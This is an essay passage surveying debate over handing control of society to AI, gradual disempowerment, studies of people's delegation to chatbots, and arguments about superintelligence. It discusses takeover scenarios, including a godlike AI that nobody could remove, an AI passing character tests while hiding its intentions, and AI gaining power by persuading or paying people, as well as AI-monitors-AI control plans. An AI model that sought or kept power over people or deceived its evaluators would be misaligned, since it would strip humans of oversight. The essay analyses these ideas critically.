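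Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the dispute, describes a distinction that Alexander draws. Successionists think that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Ginevra Davis, for example, has called humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main program. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, whose goals fit what people want from them, may serve those interests best in positions of control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and says that almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

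Parekh describes five versions of handover and draws them on a slider that starts from human government as it is today. In order, they are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. The country's army later removed elected governments that it accused of straying from his principles. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud.

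Under Pettit's test, whether the AI in such an arrangement dominated people would depend on whether they could remove it, not on how much it governed. An AI president that ran every ministry would not dominate voters who could really remove it after four years. An AI night watchman that nobody could dismiss would dominate everyone, even if it hardly ever interfered.

Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the last version, God. Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would then let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and asks why people should not simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The comparison with a service is weakest here, because a customer can cancel a service but nobody could cancel this arrangement. Even if the AI had promised to give power back on request, nobody could hold it to the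 promise.

There is still a good case for his side. Most citizens have very little influence over their governments, so they would give up little and might get much better hospitals and far fewer wars. And if superintelligence is coming anyway, somebody or something will control it. Someone choosing between a dictator with an obedient superintelligence and a benevolent machine with no dictator might sensibly choose the machine. Teslo heard a version of this argument from someone at a big AI lab, who disliked the idea of an AI ruling humanity but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought it "much better" than everyone dying.

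### Teslo and Zhou

In her reply, published on 11 November 2026, Teslo asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. This is a serious problem for Alexander, because his fifth version depends on people having done so already. A machine clever enough to run the world could probably pass any test of character people set for it, whatever it meant to do afterwards.

She also objects to the life people would lead. They would be comfortable, but a machine would do all the work, and she finds no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another. Even a unanimous vote would not fully supply the consent she finds missing, because people born after the handover would live under a ruler they never chose and could not remove.

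Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, attacks the idea of a fully aligned AI. In his view every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a single settled will that a machine could work out and act on. An AI in charge of everything would have to decide which wills win, and if its rule were permanent, the losers' defeat would be permanent too. He thinks they would be right to resist. "I do not consent", he writes, and he hopes that if the AI builders hand over power, the machine will read such objections and hand it back.

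Alexander could reply that every government has to disappoint somebody, and that a wise machine might disappoint fewer people than a parliament does. That is true, but the losers of an election can run again. Zhou objects to a settlement that nobody can reopen, which is very close to Pettit's complaint, although Zhou reaches it from a theory of minds rather than a theory of liberty. That starting point also makes his objection harder to answer than Teslo's, because better tests might one day show that an AI was benevolent, but they could not supply a single human will for it to obey if none exists.

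He also reports that he no longer expects to be able to write anonymously, because Claude Fable 5.2 can already often identify his unpublished essays as his. He is partly proud that he has a recognisable style. But anonymity has often protected people who criticise the powerful, and it would be more dangerous to contest the decisions of a ruler that could recognise every critic by her prose.

### How many insiders want it

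Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people who work outside the labs are handoverists of some kind, and that the share is higher among those with core roles at the labs. The estimate appears to be based on her conversations during her first weeks in the city, so it is an informed impression rather than a result from a sample. It also seems to cover a wide range of attitudes, since Parekh says that some of the people she describes welcome a benevolent superintelligence and others are only resigned to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share that "supports" handover.

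Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He described this as a shared intuition, not an opinion that the takeover would be good, and urged the audience to reject the consensus. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

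### The companies deny it

The dispute reached the general news on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said it had become common inside Anthropic to think that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She wrote of "a consensus" among "some employees", which leaves the number of people unclear. Critics told her that this was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will, though they were mostly defending humanity's control over its own affairs. She also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that called Anthropic's vision of a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

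Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He would not hand governing over to AI, but he thinks that giving it more independence in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and would save many lives.

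The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. In February, the chief had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Pettit's test gives no reason for alarm about that, because a hospital that lets an AI choose doses under a law that parliament can repeal does not give anyone a master.

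Two of the other remarks matter more. One was that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. Governments can be overthrown because soldiers can refuse orders, and such weapons would take away that power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also imagined, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He added that their judgments could derive from human values. Sparrow would answer that a benevolent dictator's judgments could also derive from human values. Whether people would be free in such an economy depends on whether they could overrule the AI about their own incomes.

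Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, found in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial was consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to contrary evidence was the 2023 slide, which Mowshowitz doubts had full corporate approval. Williams disagrees, and calls support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from "much more explicit" statements by other Anthropic leaders. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But people at a company can expect or even want a handover without its chief executive lying about his own view, so the evidence that Amodei is insincere looks thin.

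Another objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points out that nobody voted for the race to build machines that can replace people, and thinks voters would reject it if asked. If that is right, Amodei's company and its rivals can sincerely promise to leave government to the people while making the largest decision of all without them.

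Those rivals have denounced handover too, and they have commercial reasons to. Anthropic had gone public only the week before the report, and Mowshowitz thinks the report's reference to "top AI executives" largely reflects a line that OpenAI has been spreading. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives keeping people in control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Most plans for safe AI try to give the machine good motives, but Sparrow's argument calls for a limit on its power relative to people, because people could still resist a machine that was not too far ahead of them.

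### Whether anyone has a better plan

Such a limit would be hard to keep. Mowshowitz opposes a handover but thinks that every alternative so far is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He argues that the companies know people don't want a handover, and that they talk about democracy because they have no better solution and hope wiser AIs will help find one.

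The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has offered more detail than most, wants to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and to keep trustworthy ones far enough ahead that untrustworthy ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the attempt but says that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If that is right, people who reject handover but still want superintelligence are relying on a cap that nobody has designed.

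The essay also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle. Roon argues that for decades the organisations that succeeded were the ones that gave more of themselves over to machines, whatever their original goals. On that account, a handoff would not need a vote or an instruction to a godlike AI. Each organisation would hand over a little more because its competitors had.

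## The argument that people will give up their choices for convenience

Roon describes organisations gradually giving up control because doing so helps them succeed. Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* describes individuals doing much the same because they want a rest. In this argument, nobody deliberately puts a machine in charge of government.

### From a tiresome choice to a lost skill

Users of dating apps get sick of swiping through profiles, so Tinder has tested letting an AI choose for them. The head of Bumble, a rival app, has explored having chatbots date each other to find out which users would get on. Krook sees these as small examples of a general trade of choice for convenience. In Krook's account, people let an AI choose because they are busy or because it chooses better, and they then get less practice at choosing. Krook compares skills to muscles, which waste away without use,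 so the next time their own judgment is a little worse and letting the AI choose is a little more tempting.

A voter might start by asking an AI to summarise what each candidate promises. At the next election she might ask which candidate suits her, and a few elections later she might ask only for the name of the person to vote for.

This argument requires AI to be useful, but not hostile or able to overpower anybody. Most people stopped doing long division once they had pocket calculators. Krook goes further and concludes that it will one day be illogical for people to make their own important decisions, which does require an AI with better judgment than theirs in most of life. Someone who rejects that forecast can still think that people will lose the habit of deciding.

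Krook considers the reply that outsourcing choices is good. Insurers received 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers, so perhaps people should stop driving. But a car programmed above all to prevent harm might refuse to go out on a rainy Sunday night, and its owner would miss her best friend's birthday. Krook rejects the idea that safety and comfort could justify this, recalling that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy.

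Krook's other comparison is with the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to tour the world. The case shows how badly people can want their decisions back. But a court imposed the arrangement on Spears, and slaves never agreed to slavery, whereas the tired dater asked for help and can delete the app. Both comparisons are persuasive largely because they involve compulsion, which the argument so far lacks. Krook adds it by assuming that institutions will come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones, but that assumption needs a separate argument.

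### Why institutions respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. These systems also need people's work and thinking to function, so they can't neglect people too badly. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that need. If AI does the work and the thinking, the need goes away, even if no AI wants power and each one does what its owner asks.

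A national government shows how this could happen. Its revenue comes largely from taxes, mostly on people's work, so it has reason to keep people healthy and educated. As AI does more of the work, more of the revenue comes from the profits of AI, and schools start to look like a cost. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they ask little of everyone else.

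Next, governments automate the police and the army. A government has to avoid enraging human officers and soldiers and their families, but it would have less to fear from automated forces, which could also detect a protest before it grew. Ministers then ask AI systems which bills to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Statutes become so complicated that a citizen needs an AI to find out what her rights are.

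The voter still chooses between two candidates, Adams and Baker, and the winner still takes office. But the winner depends on machines for options and loses less by ignoring the voter.

A government that foresaw this might still accept it, because a country that kept people in every role could fall behind its rivals. Some remedies would also shift the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

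The argument is weak where it infers that states will serve people less if they need them less. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children in work, and that Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals. Both answers are fair, since no state has yet been able to do without almost all its people at once. But the examples suggest that a lot depends on how strong a country's institutions are before its need for people declines.

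*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because a slow decline would give voters many elections in which to object, if they noticed it.

### What people already hand over

The best evidence on how much people delegate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as disempowering if it led someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

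A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small AI model first removed conversations where the problem could hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

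| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row matters most for Krook's argument. A "severe" rating there means that the user left many decisions in different parts of life to the AI, as Krook predicts, and it was the rarest result in the table. A "moderate" rating was about fifty times as common and means that the user regularly left significant but separate decisions to the AI.

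These are shares of conversations and can't be converted into shares of people, because one very dependent person may account for hundreds of conversations. The researchers also looked at each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was delegating more over time.

Delegation was concentrated in private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users asked what to do and usually accepted the answer, and Claude seldom pushed them.

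Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when a user had apparently acted on Claude's words against her own values, for example by sending a message and then writing "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such actions in 0.018% of the main sample. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving good ratings. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the pattern should worry any company that trains its models on ratings. It also suggests a limit to Krook's process, because people who regret taking advice may stop asking for it.

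Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

People often act on what a chatbot tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives a figure of 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Krook expects people to give up their choices in return for better lives, but the participants' well-being did not improve. That may be too harsh a test, since even good advice, such as to see a dentist, wouldn't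 make anyone happier within two weeks.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

Delegating is much less risky for someone who can tell a bad adviser from a good one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can do this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 hard questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. In the last, the AI disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she changed her mind.

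When participants learned the right answer after every conversation, they came to trust the assistant that was always right more than the one that was always wrong, following the first 67% of the time and the second 21%. Without that feedback, they didn't learn to tell the two apart, and followed the first 38% of the time and the second 48%.

Even feedback gave limited protection. The first experiment, with 123 students, ended by asking each student a question they had felt unsure about. After seeing the assistant get all four earlier answers wrong, students still adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had chosen questions that people find confusing and told the AI to be as persuasive as possible, so everyday advice should mislead people less often. But people seldom learn whether everyday advice was right, and Jones and colleagues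 mention politics as a field where they may never find out.

Another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn a reward for accuracy.

Other results are more encouraging. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that an AI's advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded people as much as a human's did, although they rated human advisers as more trustworthy. But few people adopted advice that came with a bad justification, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), which reviews this research.

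AI can also improve people's judgment. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and America faced four scenarios where people usually make errors of judgment, such as persisting with something because they have already paid for it. AI advice could reduce these errors, depending on the error and on how the researchers designed the AI.

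### Losing a skill in a quarter of an hour

Krook also predicts that people who rely on AI get worse at doing things themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

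That experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak solvers who worked alone but kept those who had copied answers from the AI. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 10%, against 7%, but that difference could have been chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, both gaps came back. People who had lost the AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, against 89%, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

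How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had an AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

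Convenience also affects how much people rely on AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied how easy it was to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when it was easier, and those who had asked did worse once the AI was no longer available.

These experiments support the first turn of Krook's cycle but fall far short of showing the whole cycle. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the AI away, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, so some may have skipped out of annoyance rather than reduced ability. Solving fraction problems is also very different from choosing a husband or a government. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes more broadly that nobody has shown AI eroding skills across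 a whole population, and that current measurements can't settle whether it does.

### When delegation is free

Someone could accept all this evidence and still deny that people who rely on AI have lost their autonomy. A person may decide on reflection that somebody else has better judgment. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever seems best has made a decision about her own life, and so has a monk who takes a vow of obedience. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill isn't always disempowering either. For example, someone who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go.

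This reply is right about a lot of delegation. Suppose the voter has only one free evening before the election. She tells an AI that she cares most about hospitals, then housing. It compares the candidates' records, recommends Adams and explains why. She finds the reasons convincing and votes for Adams. She set the priorities and decided to ask, and she is as responsible for the vote as a minister is for a letter her staff drafted.

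Now suppose the AI's owner wants Baker to win, and the AI leaves out the story about his bribes. She hasn't agreed to that, so her delegation is no longer informed. She needs to know whose interests the adviser serves and roughly how reliable it is. Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that reliability is hard to judge without feedback, and she won't get any, because an election doesn't reveal which candidate was the correct answer. Testing the AI on subjects she feels sure about may not help much. Participants in the experiments began with questions they had answered confidently, and without feedback they still didn't learn which assistant to trust, perhaps because half of their confident answers were wrong. She can ask the AI for reasons or consult a second AI with a different owner, and though neither is foolproof, both are better than asking only for a candidate's name.

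She must also be able to take the decision back. She will always be legally free to ignore the AI, but after twenty years of asking only for a name, she may not know where to start. She may well stay at home, much as she might press a skip button. If the results on hints carry over to politics, asking for arguments instead of a name would keep her in practice. Delegation can sometimes be free even if it can't be undone. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, because he wanted to hear the Sirens and survive. But he was tied up for an afternoon, for a purpose of his own, and binding oneself for life would be much harder to justify. John Stuart Mill, whom Krook quotes in defence of autonomy, thought nobody could freely sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

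Finally, she needs a real alternative, and a good new option doesn't take away the old one. Even in the "catch-22" Krook describes, where people must either obey a wiser machine or insist on their freedom and live worse, they still have both options. If the AI picks better candidates than she does, she can still pick her own and put up with the result, just as people cook for themselves when a restaurant would do it better.

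Using an AI is less of a choice when other people's delegation makes it too hard to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect parts of life to become impossible without an AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. If candidates had AIs write 4,000-page programmes for other AIs to read, a voter would have to use an AI or vote without knowing what the programmes said. She might know all about her AI adviser and be free to replace it every week, but she wouldn't have chosen to have one.

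Even then, she would have lost autonomy more clearly than free will. She would still pass Fischer and Ravizza's test as long as news of the bribes could turn her against Baker, whatever the AI recommended.

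## The charge that technologists overrate intelligence and the power it brings

The arguments about hacking, benevolent rule and convenience assume very different amounts of AI power, so a critic who shows that this power has limits will refute some of them but barely weaken the others.

| Argument | What an AI must be able to do | If AI never gets far beyond people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will hack people's choices | Know a person slightly better than she knows herself, so that someone can use this to push her | Harari's 2018 version survives. His 2026 version, in which AI escapes human control, falls |
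| A benevolent AI will rule people | Overrule humanity, with nobody able to stop it | Falls |
| People will give up choosing | Be useful enough that people would rather ask it than decide | Survives, though people have less reason to hand over important decisions |

Most sceptics dispute claims about superintelligence, so their objections apply mainly to the argument about benevolent rule. Neither a dating app nor a political campaign trying to learn which of a voter's fears to stir needs a machine that can outthink humanity.

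### Whether anything lies far above human intelligence

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, begins with the premises that he thinks Bostrom needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so thinking is physically possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and a good enough computer could imitate it.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
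4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and wouldn't need years of schooling each time it changed.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself in order to reach them.

If all six are true, an AI that reaches the human level can start redesigning itself. Each version will be better at redesign than the last, until the process reaches some natural limit. Cegłowski illustrates this with a robot that tells jokes. It spends a weekend making itself funnier while its makers are at home, and on Monday it tells them a joke so good that they die laughing, as everyone else soon does.

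He is fairly generous to the early premises. Someone who had only ever seen a cheetah, he says, might wrongly think nothing could go faster. Motorcycles are faster, but evolution had no direct route to them, and it might also have had no route to minds far cleverer than ours. The cleverest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he says nobody knows how to find out. But he also doubts that intelligence can be turned up like the speed of a processor, and suggests that much greater intelligence might bring crippling despair.

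That doubt is the main argument of Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Kelly rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, Einstein higher up and AI about to climb past him. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He thinks minds follow the engineer's rule that improving one thing makes something else worse, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He expected AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of thinking, none of them general-purpose. He also argues that nothing else in the physical world is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit too, and asks why people couldn't already have reached it.

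Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum that a machine could exceed people on every dimension of intelligence that matters, which would make it smarter than they are even by Kelly's standards. He doesn't think it would have to, though. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it is also meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

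That is a good reply, but it leaves open which dimensions matter. A human alone in a forest with an angry chimpanzee is in serious trouble. People have power over chimpanzees because millions of people cooperate, write things down and make rifles, all of which are only distantly related to a high score on an intelligence test. Bostrom did list the abilities an AI would need to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Kelly would presumably say that an AI could be superb at two of these and hopeless at the rest.

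The argument from infinity is much weaker. An AI could be far more intelligent than people without being infinitely intelligent, unless the limit on intelligence is close to the human level. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, gives reasons to think it isn't. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal, whereas engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. And in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best.

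A mathematical proof has since given a clear answer to Kelly's question. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. Humans had failed to prove the hypothesis without a machine for more than 160 years, so if mathematical ability has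 a ceiling, it is higher than the best unaided mathematicians have reached.

Kelly's forecast about general-purpose minds also looks wrong now, since the same models prove theorems, write software and give marriage advice. In 2017 he complained that nobody could show him a measure on which AI was doubling at regular intervals. The research organisation METR now measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as an hour and a half on 20 April 2026 and three hours and six minutes on 8 May, after METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One jump doesn't establish a regular doubling, but it is the kind of evidence Kelly said he couldn't find. To his credit, he ended the article by saying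 that he could be wrong.

### Whether an AI could make itself much smarter

Cegłowski argues that an AI could be better than any mathematician and still be unable to set off runaway self-improvement. He compares the problem to brain surgery. He can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived, because everything in a brain is connected to everything else. He thinks artificial networks are much the same. Their makers train fairly simple programs on huge amounts of data, and the result is opaque, with no obvious way to improve it except more training on more data. He adds that clever animals have long childhoods, and suspects that an AI would need decades of contact with slow-moving humans before it could enslave any of them.

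Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, puts a related objection into mathematics. Bostrom says that the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent equals the effort going into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, t is time, O is the effort and R is the resistance, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Human researchers supply some of the effort and the AI supplies the rest, with the AI's share growing as it gets cleverer. If the resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the "explosion". But Benthall points out that the resistance might grow too, because a system will probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one.

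Some invented numbers show how much the resistance matters. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1, and the yearly effort is half its intelligence plus a constant 0.5 from its human researchers. If the resistance stays at 1, the AI has an intelligence of about 296 after ten years. If the resistance instead rises in step with the effort, the AI gains exactly 1 every year and reaches 11. This steady growth is not an explosion, but it might not be very comforting either. Nobody has a unit for intelligence, so nobody can say what an AI with an intelligence of 11 would be able to do.

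Benthall then asks how much resistance an AI would really meet, and takes prediction as his test, because predicting things well helps with almost any goal, including manipulating people. He models a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is how likely a hypothesis seemed before the data came in. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, P(D) is how likely the data are overall, and P(H|D) is how likely the hypothesis is once the data are in.

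Suppose an AI wants to predict whether a voter will choose Baker over Adams. The polls are level, so it starts at 50%. It then learns that she clicked on a story about crime, which 60% of Baker's supporters and 40% of Adams's do. Bayes' rule puts the chance that she will choose Baker at (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is 60%.

If the AI had made a mistake and got 70%, it could correct that by working on itself. It could also reach 60% faster, up to the speed of its hardware, but it can't improve on a correct calculation. It could start from a prior of 80% instead of 50%, but with no evidence for the change that would only be a guess. Another fact would help. Suppose the AI finds out that she went to a Baker rally, as 9% of his supporters do and 1% of Adams's, and suppose that within each camp the people who go to rallies are no more likely than others to click on stories about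 crime. The probability rises to about 93%. No amount of thinking would have given the AI that fact, which had to come from somebody who was at the rally or had access to her phone.

Benthall concludes that an AI trying to predict better would mostly need faster hardware and better data, and that both depend on the world around it. He rightly calls this "not a decisive argument", because the example assumes that the AI already knew what clicks and rallies reveal about voters and had extracted all the information in the data. Real predictors are far from that point. For example, two doctors can look at the same scan and only one may see the tumour. The limit exists, but Benthall doesn't show that people or machines are close to it.

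Data are also easier to get in some fields than in others. MIRI recounts that the program AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human in three days without studying human games, because it could play against itself and the rules determined who had won. It couldn't have learned about the voter that way. Benthall thinks people who worry about AI should worry about who can collect and store data, which is very close to Zuboff's concern. His argument therefore doesn't weaken the case about hacking, and may strengthen it.

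In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build a superintelligence. He was replying to several Anthropic employees, who had said publicly the day before that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he wrote, it is many inventions away, because making language models bigger won't be enough. He called the hope that the models will work out the rest for themselves a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the 1960s.

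A commenter on Newport's post objected that early in 2026 the leading models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had solved it. Another replied that such tests are self-contained exercises and don't measure raw intelligence, and both could be right. Newport doesn't say in the post which inventions are missing, so readers can't easily tell whether any of them has been made.

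Evidence about self-improvement came out two months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, although METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

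This is slow and rather ordinary self-improvement. The models do engineering and research on the company's chips and help train the next model. Cegłowski's point about brain surgery doesn't apply, since no model has to modify itself. Benthall's point still holds, because the next doubling may be harder than the last, and a company that runs short of chips can't get more just by thinking. But Newport was too quick to treat the whole idea as a story people tell instead of discussing technology.

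### From intelligence to power

Cegłowski's best arguments concern what intelligence lets someone do. In a talk on Idle Words, he asks how Stephen Hawking, who used a wheelchair, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and devote his career to feline psychology, but he couldn't make the cat go in if it didn't want to. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it would have to persuade people to do things. Einstein could have tried to grab the cat, but that has nothing to do with intelligence, and he might have failed. Cegłowski also gives the example of Australia in the 1930s, which sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were ruining farmers' crops. The emus scattered, and the soldiers gave up.

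These examples show that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee that others will do what you want in the short term. They support his argument less well over a longer period. People decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they have kittens. Australian farmers had more success with fences and bounties than the army had with machine guns. Hawking would have asked somebody else to pick up the cat, and an AI that can't lift anything could do the same if it could pay or persuade people.

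Kelly makes the same complaint about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. No intelligence could cure cancer just by reading and thinking about every paper on it, because cells take days or years to respond to an experiment. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. In politics, a machine with a brilliant plan for winning an election would still have to wait until polling day to see whether it worked.

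Both writers think that people who admire intelligence credit individual minds with abilities that belong to whole societies. Cegłowski notes that in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor stranded with a few others can make a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were on that island, it would take them centuries to make a microchip. An AI isn't stranded, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and works inside people's banks and laboratories. But it needs those banks and laboratories, and for now people run them.

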